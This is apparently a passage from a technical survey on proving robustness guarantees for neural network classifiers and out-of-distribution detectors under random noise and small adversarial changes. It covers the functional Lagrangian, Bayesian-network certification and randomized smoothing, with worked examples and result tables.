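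With these values, the tail condition adds only the requirement that the noise average zero. By Hoeffding's lemma, any noise that averages zero and stays within 0.04 of zero is sub-Gaussian with σ = 0.04. Using that smaller σ would have required no further assumptions, and in the example the 0.17% limit would then hold at a shift of 4 instead of 10.

The independence assumption excludes some realistic noise. A flickering lamp that brightens the whole image by 0.04 half the time and darkens it by 0.04 the other half meets both conditions at every pixel. But all the pixels change together, so the sum shifts by the full 31.4 every time, and the guarantee does not cover this noise.

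### The functional Lagrangian

No computer can try every distribution in P_noise. The functional Lagrangian, the method that Berrada and colleagues developed, breaks the problem into one smaller problem per layer. Write x₀ for the noisy image, x₁ for the values after the first layer, and so on up to the logits x_K. Let p_k be the distribution of x_k, and let π_k(y | x) be the probability density with which the next layer turns x into y. The distributions at neighbouring layers must satisfy

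p_{k+1}(y) = ∫ π_k(y | x) p_k(x) dx for every y.

The task is to maximize E[c(x_K)] over p₀ in the permitted set, subject to these equations. Here c is the softmax probability of label i minus p_max, so the requirement holds if the maximum, OPT, is at most zero.

Lagrangian methods replace a constraint in an optimisation problem with a term in the objective that penalises violations, weighted by a multiplier. A multiplier is ordinarily a number, but this problem has one equation for every possible y, so the multiplier for a layer is a function of y, λ_{k+1}(y).

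Let λ̂_{k+1}(x) be the average of λ_{k+1} over the next layer's output when that layer receives x. If the distributions satisfy the equations, then λ_{k+1}(x_{k+1}) and λ̂_{k+1}(x_k) have the same average. Adding one and subtracting the other therefore changes nothing, and doing this at every layer gives

E[c(x_K)] = E[c(x_K) − λ_K(x_K)] + Σ E[λ̂_{k+1}(x_k) − λ_k(x_k)] + E[λ̂₁(x₀)],

where the sum runs over k from 1 to K − 1. Every term now involves the values at only one layer. The next step is to maximise each term separately, ignoring that the distributions at different layers have to fit together:

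g(λ) = max [c(x_K) − λ_K(x_K)] + Σ max [λ̂_{k+1}(x_k) − λ_k(x_k)] + max E[λ̂₁(x₀)].

The maxima at the intermediate layers and the output run over single points. Nothing restricts the distributions there, so the worst one puts all its weight on the worst point. The last maximum still runs over the permitted set of distributions, and this is where the proof uses what is known about the noise.

The total g(λ) is at least OPT for all multipliers, because each term in it is at least as large as the term it replaced. The requirement is therefore proved if g(λ) ≤ 0 for even one choice of multipliers. A computer can search for good multipliers by gradient descent, which isn't guaranteed to find the best ones. A poor search gives a looser bound, but the bound is still valid as long as the final value of g(λ) is computed exactly or overestimated.

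The bound is exact when the multipliers are defined backwards from λ_K = c by λ_k(x) = λ̂_{k+1}(x). All the terms except the last are then zero, and the last equals OPT. Each λ_k(x) is the average final value of c given that layer k has produced x. Computing these functions and maximising the last term is as hard as the original problem, so in practice the multipliers come from simple families.

### The method on a problem small enough to solve by hand

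Berrada and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a single random layer. Its input X₀ has mean 0 and variance 1 and lies in [−1, 1]. Its output X₁ follows a normal distribution with mean X₀² and variance 1, truncated to [0, 1]. They seek an upper bound on E[exp(−X₁)]. The paper gives about 0.37, which is below the true value and so is not a valid upper bound.

The true value can be worked out exactly. X₀² is never more than 1, and its average must be 1, so X₀ is always −1 or 1. X₁ is therefore a normal variable with mean 1 and variance 1, truncated to [0, 1]. Its density is φ(x − 1)/0.341, where φ is the standard normal density and 0.341 is the probability that the variable would land in [0, 1] without truncation. Multiplying out the exponentials shows that e^(−x)φ(x − 1) = e^(−1/2)φ(x). The integral of φ from 0 to 1 is also 0.341, so

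E[exp(−X₁)] = e^(−1/2) · 0.341/0.341 = e^(−1/2) ≈ 0.607.

Someone who knows only that X₁ lies in [0, 1] gets an upper bound of 1, from the worst case X₁ = 0. A linear multiplier λ(x) = θx improves on this. The theorem gives the bound

max over x in [0, 1] of [e^(−x) − θx] + θ · E[X₁].

The average of the truncated variable is 1 − (φ(0) − φ(1))/0.341, or about 0.540. The expression in brackets is convex in x, so its maximum is at one of the ends, where it equals 1 or e^(−1) − θ. These are equal when θ = e^(−1) − 1 ≈ −0.632. For a larger θ the bound is 1 + 0.540θ, which improves as θ decreases. For a smaller θ it is 0.368 − 0.460θ, which gets worse as θ decreases. The best slope is therefore −0.632, and the bound is

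1 − 0.632 · 0.540 ≈ 0.659.

The printed figure comes from using 1, the mean before truncation, in place of 0.540, which gives 1 − 0.632 ≈ 0.37. This does not affect the theorem. Richer multipliers close most of the remaining gap. Adding a squared term, as in λ(x) = −0.943x + 0.320x², lowers the bound to about 0.609, and the exact multiplier λ(x) = e^(−x) gives 0.607.

### Linear and exponential multipliers

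Linear multipliers make the intermediate problems easy because the maximisation splits into a separate problem for each neuron. Each problem is to find the largest value of a·ReLU(z) − b·z when z lies between known limits. The expression is linear on either side of zero, so only the two limits and zero need checking. For z between −3 and 2, with a = 1 and b = 0.4, the values at −3, 0 and 2 are 1.2, 0 and 1.2. The maximum, 1.2, is the constant in 0.4z + 1.2, which is CROWN's upper bound on the ReLU over the same interval. This match is expected because Berrada and colleagues prove that, for networks without randomness, linear multipliers reproduce an earlier Lagrangian method, which is equivalent to a standard linear relaxation.

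At the first layer, a linear multiplier takes only the average of the noise into account. To use the tails as well, they add an exponential term:

λ₁(x) = αᵀx + exp(γᵀx + κ).

If the first layer computes wx₀ + b and the clean image is μ, independence turns the average of the exponential into a product with one factor per pixel. The sub-Gaussian condition limits each factor, and the product is at most

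exp(γᵀ(wμ + b) + κ + σ²‖wᵀγ‖²/2).

The printed formula leaves out γᵀwμ. The problem at the next layer subtracts exp(γᵀx + κ), which is very large when x is far in the direction of γ, so values that the noise hardly ever produces no longer dominate the maximum.

For the neuron that adds up 784 noisy pixels, let s be the shift in the sum, and suppose the next neuron computes ReLU(s − 10). Using only the range of the noise, the upper bound on the next neuron's average output is 21.4. A linear multiplier, which also uses the fact that s averages zero, lowers this bound to 10.7. With σ = 0.1, an exponential multiplier lowers it to 0.0005. The improvement is much smaller in a real network, partly because all the later layers still use linear multipliers.

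### The softmax term

At the output, the method has to compute the largest value of softmax(x)ᵢ − λᵀx when each logit lies in a known range. This function can have several peaks. Suppose there are two labels, the second logit is fixed at 0, and the first is a number z between −2 and 2 with multiplier 0.2. The value is 0.519 at z = −2 and 0.481 at z = 2. Between these endpoints, the slope is zero where the first label's probability p satisfies p(1 − p) = 0.2. One solution, p = 0.724, gives z = 0.96 and a value of 0.531, which is the maximum over the range.

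The general algorithm works in the same way. At the maximum, each logit is at its lower limit, at its upper limit or somewhere between, so d labels give 3ᵈ combinations. For each combination, the algorithm finds the points where the slope is zero for all the logits in between, using

pⱼ = λⱼ/(mⱼ − κ),

where pⱼ is the softmax probability of label j, mⱼ is 1 for label i and 0 for the others, and κ is now the probability of label i. All the unknown probabilities depend on the one number κ, which is a root of a polynomial. The algorithm keeps the best point that respects the limits. (The equation for κ should contain (mⱼ − r)λⱼ, where r is the probability label i would have if only the logits at their limits counted. The paper prints mⱼ(1 − r)λⱼ.)

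Ten labels give 59,049 combinations, which a cluster can work through in milliseconds, but a hundred labels would give about 5 × 10⁴⁷. In *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification*, Wei, Wu and colleagues (2023) offer an alternative to checking every combination. They derive concave upper bounds on the softmax, which are somewhat loose but have a single peak that standard convex optimisation can find.

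Their tightest upper bound starts from the logarithm of a softmax probability, which is concave. An exponential would turn this logarithm back into a probability, and the bound replaces that exponential with a straight line between its end values. For example, if the logits of two labels differ by at most 2, the probability lies between 0.119 and 0.881. When the logits are equal, the true probability is 0.5 and this bound gives 0.665, while a second bound in the same paper, built from a sum of exponentials and its reciprocal, gives 0.790. A concave function stays concave when a linear multiplier is subtracted, so a bound of this kind could replace the enumeration when there are many labels.

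### How much the method can certify

The experiments measure OOD detection by the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen familiar image gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one. A perfect detector has an AUC of 100%, and assigning confidences at random would give 50%. If two familiar images have confidences of 0.9 and 0.6 and two unfamiliar ones have 0.5 and 0.7, the familiar image has the higher confidence in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUC is 75%.

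For the guaranteed AUC, the verifier replaces each unfamiliar image's confidence with a proven upper bound over all permitted noise. If those bounds are 0.8 and 0.95, a familiar image has the higher confidence in only one comparison, and the guaranteed AUC is 25%. The adversarial AUC instead uses the highest confidence that an attack on the image finds. The true worst-case AUC lies between the two.

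Berrada and colleagues first tested networks with built-in randomness, allowing each pixel of the image to change by up to ε. One small network had random weights, and the others used dropout, which switches off randomly chosen neurons on each run. The networks learned to classify either handwritten digits or the ten classes of CIFAR-10, and the unfamiliar images were letters or pictures from CIFAR-100. The baseline, bound propagation, uses only guaranteed ranges. All AUC figures are percentages.

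| Network | ε | Guaranteed AUC, bound propagation | Guaranteed AUC, functional Lagrangian | AUC under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, random weights | 0.01 | 55.4 | 65.0 | 86.9 |
| Digits, random weights | 0.03 | 38.5 | 53.1 | 88.6 |
| Digits, random weights | 0.05 | 18.9 | 36.1 | 88.8 |
| Digits, LeNet with dropout | 0.01 | 0.0 | 29.8 | 71.6 |
| Digits, LeNet with dropout | 0.03 | 0.0 | 14.1 | 57.6 |
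| Digits, LeNet with dropout | 0.05 | 0.0 | 3.1 | 44.0 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 with dropout | 0.001 | 0.0 | 25.6 | 60.9 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-32 with dropout | 0.001 | 0.0 | 25.8 | 64.7 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-64 with dropout | 0.001 | 0.0 | 29.5 | 67.4 |

On VGG-64, the method raised the guarantee from zero to 29.5% and added a median of 49 seconds per image to the 372 seconds taken by bound propagation. But 29.5% is lower than random scores would achieve, so it does not show that the detector is useful under attack. The detector still achieved 67.4% under the attack that was tried. The 38-point gap between that result and the guarantee could come from a loose proof, a weak attack or both, and the experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

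A larger ε allows every change that a smaller one does, so the worst-case AUC cannot rise as ε grows. In the first three rows, however, the measured AUC rose from 86.9% to 88.8%, which suggests that the attack missed the most damaging changes.

The second experiment, the one with unknown noise, used a deterministic convolutional network for digits. The noise could follow any distribution in the class described above. Bound propagation guaranteed an AUC of 5.4%, linear multipliers 5.6% and linear-exponential multipliers 23.2%.

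The three percentages are for guarantees of different strength. The bound-propagation result holds for all noise within the range, including the flickering lamp. The result with linear multipliers requires the noise to average zero. The 23.2% result uses an exponential term, which also requires the noise to be independent from pixel to pixel. An engineer who cannot justify assuming independence can claim only about 5%. The paper reports no attack for this experiment, so readers can't tell how close 23.2% is to the best possible guarantee.

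### Where the guarantees run out

The method handles only distributions with bounded support, which excludes Gaussian noise unless its tails are cut off. A Gaussian value falls within three standard deviations of its mean 99.7% of the time, but all 784 pixels of a digit image do so together only 12% of the time. A proof that covers nearly all the noise therefore needs wider limits, which loosen the bound.

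The limits on each layer's values come from a separate round of bound propagation, and Berrada and colleagues point out that their guarantees depend heavily on it. When they switched to plain interval arithmetic for the layers with random weights, the guarantee for VGG-16 fell from 25.6% to 21.7%. *BNN-DP* (2023) found the functional Lagrangian's bounds loose even on tiny random networks and attributed this to the method allowing for the worst combination of weights at each layer, however improbable.

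The images are also small, at most 32 by 32 pixels, and the permitted changes are tiny. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the ε of 0.001 in the CIFAR-10 tests is about a quarter of the smallest brightness step in an ordinary 8-bit image.

### Training a network so that the proof is easy

All of these networks were what Berrada and colleagues call verification-agnostic, meaning that their training made no allowance for later proofs. Bitterwolf and colleagues had taken the opposite approach a year earlier with a method called GOOD. It uses interval arithmetic to bound how far each logit can rise above each other logit when every pixel moves by up to ε. If u_{kl} is the bound for logits k and l, the confidence in label k is at most

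1 / Σ exp(−u_{kl}),

where the sum includes l = k, for which u is zero. With ten labels and no logit able to exceed another by more than 1, the confidence stays below 1/(1 + 9e^(−1)), or 23%. GOOD trains the network to keep these differences small on a large collection of unrelated images. For the chimpanzee photograph, one GOOD network has a proven maximum confidence of 22.7% within a distance of 0.01.

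Interval bounds loosen with depth, so GOOD works only with fairly shallow networks, which are less accurate. Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, solved this by separating the two jobs. Their system, ProoD, combines an ordinary classifier with a small discriminator that estimates the probability q(x) that an image is familiar. The final probability of label k among K labels is

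q(x) · classifier(x)ₖ + (1 − q(x))/K.

The classifier's output is at most 1, so the confidence is at most 1/K + q(x)(K − 1)/K, and bounding it requires a proof only about the discriminator. If the proof shows that q stays below 0.2 around an unfamiliar image, then with ten labels the confidence stays below 0.28. The confidence of ReLU networks also generally approaches 1 as an input moves far from all the training data. The same construction corrects this fault by making ProoD's confidence fall to 1/K.

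The table compares some of the results, all in percent except ε. The guaranteed figures hold for any change of up to ε per pixel.

| Method | Familiar and unfamiliar images | ε | Accuracy | AUC without noise | Guaranteed AUC | AUC under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GOOD | Digits, letters | 0.3 | 98.7 | 99.0 | 3.3 | 53.8 |
| GOOD | House numbers (SVHN), CIFAR-10 | 0.03 | 96.3 | 99.7 | 98.1 | 98.4 |
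| GOOD | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | 0.01 | 90.1 | 85.6 | 42.3 | 48.2 |
| ProoD | CIFAR-10, house numbers | 0.01 | 95.0 | 98.3 | 53.3 | 54.1 |
| ProoD | CIFAR-100, house numbers | 0.01 | 77.2 | 91.5 | 19.7 | 19.8 |
| ProoD | ImageNet animals, flowers | 0.01 | 97.3 | 96.9 | 57.5 | 58.0 |

Training for verifiability greatly narrows the gap between the proven results and those found by attack. On CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, GOOD guarantees 42.3% at ten times the ε at which the functional Lagrangian guaranteed 29.5% for VGG-64. The networks differ, so the comparison is rough, but Meinke and colleagues also judge the guarantees from such training to be significantly better. For ProoD, the gap is so small that a better verifier could add very little, and the low figures that remain are due to the networks.

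Because these guarantees are pointwise, they are also useful for the original requirement. If no permitted change raises the confidence above p_max, then no noise distribution over those changes can raise the average above p_max, whether or not the pixels are independent. Someone who can train the network from scratch may therefore never need the functional Lagrangian's proofs about sets of distributions, which are meant for networks that already exist.

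Adversarial training, which trains the network on attacked images, offers no proof but often appears to do better than certified methods. *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!* (2022) concludes that certified detectors cannot compete with adversarially trained ones at an ε of 8/255, or about 0.03. Meinke and colleagues got more mixed results at 0.01. On CIFAR-10, ProoD's guaranteed AUC was higher than the attacked AUC of two adversarially trained rivals on three of four test sets. On CIFAR-100, with house numbers as the unfamiliar images, one rival, ATOM, had an AUC of 67% under attack, compared with ProoD's guaranteed 19.7%, but ATOM's accuracy was nine points lower. They add that a stronger attack could still lower the rivals' figures, whereas no attack can push ProoD below its guarantee.

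A user who deploys a detector has to pick one threshold, and the certificates at a single threshold are much weaker than the AUC suggests. Meinke and colleagues found that with the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, no method, including their own, could prove a useful limit on the share of manipulated unfamiliar images that would also be accepted.

### Averaging over noise on purpose

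If a system adds the noise itself, the noise distribution is known. *Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (Franco, Korth and colleagues, 2023) uses the average softmax under Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ as the confidence. This is the expected softmax from the original requirement, for one known distribution. The image at the centre of that distribution is still unknown, because an attacker may have moved it by a distance of up to r, measured as the square root of the summed squared pixel changes.

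Averaging over Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ makes any network's confidence change slowly as the image changes. Franco and colleagues prove that moving the image by r raises the confidence by at most √(2/π) · r/σ. They state their theorem only for a confidence p above one half, and at the largest distance it covers, the bound exceeds 1 once p is above about 0.66. A good detector should have a confidence below one half on unfamiliar images, but the slope in their proof also holds there and still gives a usable bound.

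*Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a survey of networks with limited slope, describes a tighter version of the same bound. Let Φ be the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. After a move of size r, Φ⁻¹(p) changes by at most r/σ, so the new confidence is at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + r/σ). For p = 0.3 and a move of half a standard deviation, this bound is 0.49, while the simple slope bound is 0.70.

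These certificates work for networks of any size and need no special training. However, nobody can compute the average exactly for a large network. Franco and colleagues estimate it from many noisy copies of the image, which is slow and makes the certificate only probably sound. *Adversarially Robust Industrial Anomaly Detection Through Diffusion Model* (2024) reports a certified AUC of 98.2% at a distance of 0.2 for one type of product in a set of factory photographs. Adding more noise would extend the distance, but it can hide the defects that the detector is meant to find.

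### Other ways to describe what is unknown

Engineers often know the mean and covariance of a sensor's noise better than its range. Kishida (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Safety Verification of Neural Networks via Worst-Case CVaR*, proves safety for every input distribution with a given mean and covariance, including distributions with unbounded support. The method limits the conditional value at risk (CVaR) of a violation score, which is the score's average over the worst cases, for example the worst 5%. If the average over the worst 5% is at most zero, violations happen at most 5% of the time. The limit also accounts for how severe those violations are.

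Knowing the covariance is a weaker assumption than independence, so it gives looser bounds on the tails. Suppose the noise on the 784 pixels has a standard deviation of 0.04 and no correlation. The mean and covariance alone guarantee only that the sum shifts by more than 27 with probability at most 0.17%, whereas independence and the range of 0.04 gave the same probability bound for a shift of more than 4. The method by Pifarre-Esquerda and colleagues allows the dependence itself to be partly unknown, but its computation grows too quickly with the number of inputs to be practical for images. The recent verifier by Li and colleagues instead assumes a single, fully known input distribution.

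A detector that also learns from the images it meets in use faces another unknown, because some of those images may be attempts to mislead it. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) certifies the false-alarm rate (the share of familiar inputs wrongly flagged) of one such detector, WARDEN. In a stress test, an attacker moved every unfamiliar input part of the way towards the nearest familiar one. The false-alarm rate never rose, and it fell from 5.8% to 4.5%. But the share of unfamiliar inputs that WARDEN caught dropped from 61.5% with no attack to 21.6% when the attacker moved them a quarter of the way, and to 0.4% at three quarters. Each rate is an expected value that needs its own constraint, and the certificate covered only the false-alarm rate.

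## Robustness of classifiers that average over random weights or noise

Some classifiers produce each answer by averaging over random weights or noise. A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights instead of one fixed value for each. Training uses the data to update a prior distribution into a posterior. The exact posterior is too hard to compute, so developers usually approximate it with a Gaussian. To classify an image, the user draws several sets of weights, runs the network with each and averages the softmax outputs. A dropout network works the same way if it keeps switching off random neurons after training.

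A smoothed classifier randomizes its input rather than its weights. It adds Gaussian noise to many copies of the image, runs an ordinary "base" classifier on each copy and returns the most frequent label.

### Three requirements on random weights

Let T be the set of permitted versions of an image, for example all images that differ from it by at most ε in every pixel. Let i be the correct label and f_w the network with weights w. Researchers have used "robustness" or "safety" for at least three different requirements on such a network.

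| Name used here | Formula |
|---|---|
| Joint safety | Pr_w[f_w(x) ranks i first for every x in T] ≥ p_min |
| Per-input safety | Pr_w[f_w(x) ranks i first] ≥ p_min, for every x in T |
| Averaged robustness | E_w[softmax(f_w(x))ⱼ − softmax(f_w(x))ᵢ] ≤ 0, for every x in T and every wrong label j |

Suppose there are three equally likely weight settings and three permitted versions of the image, and each setting misclassifies a different version. No setting is right on all three versions, so the joint safety probability is 0. Two of the three settings are right on any given version, so the per-input safety probability is 2/3. Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues (2020), in *Probabilistic Safety for Bayesian Neural Networks*, prove that the joint probability cannot exceed the per-input one, because weights that are right on every version are also right on any one of them.

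Averaged robustness also depends on the probability each setting gives the right label. Suppose there are two labels and three settings, two of which are right. If those two give the right label a probability of 0.9 and the third gives it 0.2, the average is 0.67 and the classifier passes. If they give it 0.55 and the third gives it 0.05, the average is 0.38 and the classifier fails. A classifier can also pass when only one setting is right. If that setting gives the right label 0.99 and the other two give it 0.45, the average is 0.63.

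The right requirement depends on how the system uses its weights. If it draws one set of weights and keeps it, an attacker can search for an image that fools that network, so joint safety matters. If it draws new weights for each image after the attacker has chosen the image, per-input safety is enough. Berrada and colleagues argue for averaging over the weights because that is how people use Bayesian networks in practice.

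### Boxes of safe weights

Wicker and colleagues prove lower bounds on joint safety by finding safe boxes in the space of weights. Their algorithm draws a set of weights from the posterior and puts an interval around each weight to form a box. It then runs bound propagation with ranges for both the weights and the pixels. If this shows that the correct label always scores highest, every network in the box is safe on every permitted image. The algorithm repeats this many times, merges overlapping safe boxes and adds up their probabilities. The random draws only determine where the boxes go, so the bound holds with certainty.

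As an example, a network with one weight w outputs w·x, where x can be anything from 1 to 2 and w is Gaussian with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.25. The output must be at least 0.5 for every x. This holds whenever w is at least 0.5, so the true probability of a safe weight is 0.977. If w is in the box from 0.75 to 1.25, the output is between 0.75 and 2.5, so every weight in the box is safe. The probability that w falls in this box is 0.683, which is therefore a lower bound on the true probability.

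*Tight Verification of Probabilistic Robustness in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Batten, Hosseini and Lomuscio, 2024) describes a method that keeps enlarging a box until the check fails. In the example, it would reach the box from 0.5 to 1.5, which proves a bound of 0.954. A second version uses the network's gradient to extend the box further in directions that should not reduce the correct label's lead. In the example, it extends the box toward larger values of w, which brings the bound close to 0.977.

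Boxes work badly when there are many weights, because all the weights must fall inside their intervals at once. Batten and colleagues point out that with 1,000 weights, intervals of three standard deviations on each side cover less than 8% of the posterior. A digit classifier with one hidden layer of 512 neurons has about 407,000 parameters. A single box centred on the mean would need intervals of about 4.8 standard deviations on each side to contain half of that classifier's posterior.

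Wicker and colleagues tested the method on a small collision-avoidance network with four inputs and 512 hidden neurons. They proved that four properties each held with probability at least 0.97, in 26 to 136 seconds with interval arithmetic. For one of the networks they trained on the MNIST digits, which had two layers of 512 neurons, they reported a bound within 5% of an estimate from 500 sampled networks.

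Batten and colleagues later found an error in the published code that affected this probability. With the error corrected and a fixed amount of computation per image, the original method proved an average joint safety of 22% for that network, and their method proved 26%. The improvement was larger on networks with one hidden layer, for instance from 10% to 37% with 512 neurons and ε = 0.025. On a network for CIFAR-10 photographs, the best average was 36%, even with no change to the image allowed.

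Other researchers estimate such probabilities without a proof. *Statistical Guarantees for the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019) uses sampling with a bound on the error, so its results are probably sound. *Dirichlet Scale Mixture Priors for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) uses a standard attack to estimate the probability that some nearby input changes the softmax output by more than a set amount. An attack can miss such inputs, so the estimate may make a network look safer than it is.

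### Proving the averaged answer

Berrada and colleagues used the functional Lagrangian to check averaged robustness on the MNIST networks that Wicker and colleagues had trained. The table shows the percentage of the first 500 test images that each method certified. The last column shows the accuracy under an attack, which is an upper limit on the percentage that any valid method can certify.

| Hidden layers | Neurons per layer | ε | Bound propagation | Functional Lagrangian | Accuracy under attack |
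|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 128 | 0.025 | 67.0 | 77.2 | 82.6 |
| 1 | 256 | 0.025 | 66.2 | 76.4 | 82.6 |
| 1 | 512 | 0.025 | 60.2 | 74.6 | 82.8 |
| 2 | 256 | 0.001 | 57.0 | 70.0 | 79.4 |
| 2 | 512 | 0.001 | 79.6 | 87.4 | 89.2 |
| 2 | 1,024 | 0.001 | 39.4 | 42.4 | 74.8 |

For the single layer of 512 neurons, the certified share rose from 60.2% to 74.6%, or 72 more images. The extra computation took roughly 520 seconds, on top of 16 for bound propagation. With two layers of 512 neurons, the certified share is within two percentage points of the upper bound given by the attack, so it can hardly improve. With 1,024 neurons per layer, the gap is 32 points.

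The results depend heavily on the bound propagation method, as they did for unfamiliar images. Replacing linear bounds with interval arithmetic lowered the figure for the single layer of 512 neurons from 74.6% to 57.0%, which is lower than linear bounds achieved without the functional Lagrangian.

These percentages are shares of images, whereas Batten and colleagues report average probabilities for a different requirement. The two sets of results are therefore not comparable, even though six of the networks are the same.

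The weights of these networks also hardly vary, with standard deviations of around 0.00001 according to Batten and colleagues. Even if all 784 weights into a neuron moved by three standard deviations in the same direction, the neuron's input would change by less than 0.024. The networks are therefore close to ordinary ones with fixed weights, and the good results may not carry over to a posterior with substantial uncertainty.

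The functional Lagrangian needs bounded weights, so Berrada and colleagues truncate each weight's Gaussian at three standard deviations. *BNN-DP* objects that this ignores most of the posterior. In a network with two hidden layers of 48 neurons, only 0.1% of the posterior has every weight inside the limits. For the digit classifier with 407,000 parameters, the share is about 10⁻⁴⁷⁸. The proof does not cover the original network, but it is valid for a system that draws its weights from the truncated distribution, which a developer could deploy instead.

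BNN-DP, the algorithm in that paper, handles the full Gaussian posterior and works backwards from the output. Let V_K(z) be the softmax averaged over only the final layer's weights when the last hidden layer has values z. Averaging V_K over the previous layer's weights gives V_{K−1}, and so on back to V₀(x), the averaged softmax for the image x. These same functions would make the functional Lagrangian exact. BNN-DP cannot compute them exactly either, so it bounds each one above and below by piecewise linear functions.

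The step through a ReLU uses a known formula. If a neuron's input is Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation s, its average output is

μΦ(μ/s) + sφ(μ/s),

where φ and Φ are the density and the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With μ = 0 and s = 1 this is 0.40. A method that only knows that the input lies within three standard deviations has to allow for an output of 3.

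At the softmax, the simplest version of the algorithm finds a box that contains the logits with probability P and assumes the worst case outside it. Suppose that inside the box the right label's logit is between 2 and 3 and the wrong label's is between 0 and 1. The algorithm's formula then shows that the right label's softmax probability exceeds the wrong label's by at least (e² − e)/(e³ + e), or about 0.205. Outside the box, the wrong label might lead by as much as 1. The right label's average lead is therefore at least 0.205P − (1 − P), which is positive if P is above 0.83. A high probability of safe weights does not by itself prove that the averaged classifier is robust, because a few confident errors could outweigh many narrow successes.

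*BNN-DP* compares its method with the functional Lagrangian by the largest ε at which each can prove that the answer does not change. On MNIST, with one layer of 512 neurons, this ε averaged 0.0131 for BNN-DP and 0.0073 for the functional Lagrangian with its three-standard-deviation limit. The difference was much greater for networks that predict a number. For a network with 64 hidden neurons on a noisy two-dimensional sine curve, BNN-DP's guaranteed range for the average prediction was 0.041 wide, compared with 0.8 for the functional Lagrangian.

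The functional Lagrangian certified larger changes than BNN-DP on convolutional networks (0.00021 against 0.00011 on one CIFAR-10 network), but only for the truncated weights. It took over 200 seconds on those networks, while BNN-DP took about 2. According to Batten and colleagues, *Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) extends the box method to averaged robustness, again without truncating the posterior, and adds upper bounds.

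All these proofs concern the exact average over the weights, but a deployed system averages a limited number of draws. If the right label leads by 0.1 in the exact average, then by Hoeffding's inequality the chance that a given wrong label is ahead after 1,000 draws is at most about 0.7%. The requirement as written allows a lead of zero, for which no number of draws is enough. A developer can avoid this by proving a bound of −0.1 instead of 0.

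### Smoothing with Gaussian noise

Bayesian verifiers have to follow a change in the image through every layer. Randomised smoothing avoids this by adding noise to the image itself. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, define the smoothed classifier's answer at x as the label c that maximises

Pr[f(x + η) = c],

where f is the base classifier and η is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every pixel. If an attacker moves the image by δ, the noisy copies follow the same Gaussian distribution with its centre moved by δ. With two labels, the attack fails if the right label keeps more than half of the probability. Robustness up to a distance r is therefore an expected-value constraint,

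E[½ − 1{f(z) = c}] < 0,

for every input distribution in a family of shifted Gaussians, whose centres lie at a Euclidean distance of less than r from x.

The proof assumes only that the base classifier gives the right label with probability p when the noise is centred on x, so the certificate must hold for the worst classifier that fits this description. Moving the centre by δ makes points further in the direction of δ more probable than before, and points on the other side less probable. The worst classifier therefore gives the wrong label to points far enough in the direction of δ and the right label to the rest. This is an application of the Neyman–Pearson lemma.

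The two regions meet at a flat boundary perpendicular to δ. Before the attack, the right label's region must have probability p, so the boundary lies σΦ⁻¹(p) from x. After a move of length r, the boundary is only σΦ⁻¹(p) − r from the new centre, and the right label has probability

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ).

The guaranteed probability of the right label at distance r exceeds one half exactly when r < σΦ⁻¹(p). With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.28 and the certified radius is about 0.64. At a distance of 0.3, the right label still has a probability of at least 0.75.

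With more than two labels, the certified radius is (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)), where p_A is the probability of the top label and p_B is the probability of the runner-up. For σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.6 and p_B = 0.2, the radius is 0.27. Cohen and colleagues prove that no larger radius can be certified from these probabilities alone. A verifier that also used the network's internals might certify a larger radius, because a real network is rarely the least robust classifier with those probabilities.

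Because the method does not use the network's internals, it works on networks that are far too large for bound propagation. The table shows Cohen and colleagues' results on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly, with a proof that the label stays the same within the radius.

| σ | Accuracy without an attack | Radius | Certified accuracy |
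|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 0.5 | 49% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 1.0 | 37% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 2.0 | 19% |
| 1.00 | 44% | 3.0 | 12% |

More noise allows a larger certified radius but hides more of the image. The noise is also much larger than the changes it protects against. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels and σ = 0.25, a typical noise vector has length 97, while the certified radius in the first row is 0.5. If an attacker spread a change of length 0.5 evenly over the image, each colour value would move by a third of one brightness step in an 8-bit file. The attacker could instead change a single value by half of its range.

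The theorem also holds if the base classifier is random, so a developer can smooth a Bayesian network. When predictions are not labels, averaging them can give a bad prediction. *Clustered Randomized Smoothing for Stochastic Prediction Functions* (Figueiredo, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car that will either turn left ahead of another vehicle or wait for it to pass. The average of the two paths is one the car will not take. The paper's method groups the noisy predictions into clusters and smooths each cluster separately. It guarantees a lower bound on the probability that the prediction falls in certain regions, using the same r/σ shift. In a test with a simulated quadrotor, the method reduced collisions by 90% compared with the best earlier smoothing method.

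### What sampling contributes to the certificate

A theorem gives the radius from p without sampling, but p itself is estimated from noisy copies of the input, as it was for the smoothed detectors of unfamiliar images. Cohen and colleagues use a lower confidence limit for p, so the certificate is wrong only if that limit exceeds the true p.

Suppose the base classifier gives the right label on 9,200 of 10,000 noisy copies of an input. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability p that it gives the right label under noise is at least 0.901, with a 0.1% risk of error. For Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ = 0.5, the certified radius is then 0.645. Using the observed rate of 0.92 instead of this lower bound would give 0.70.

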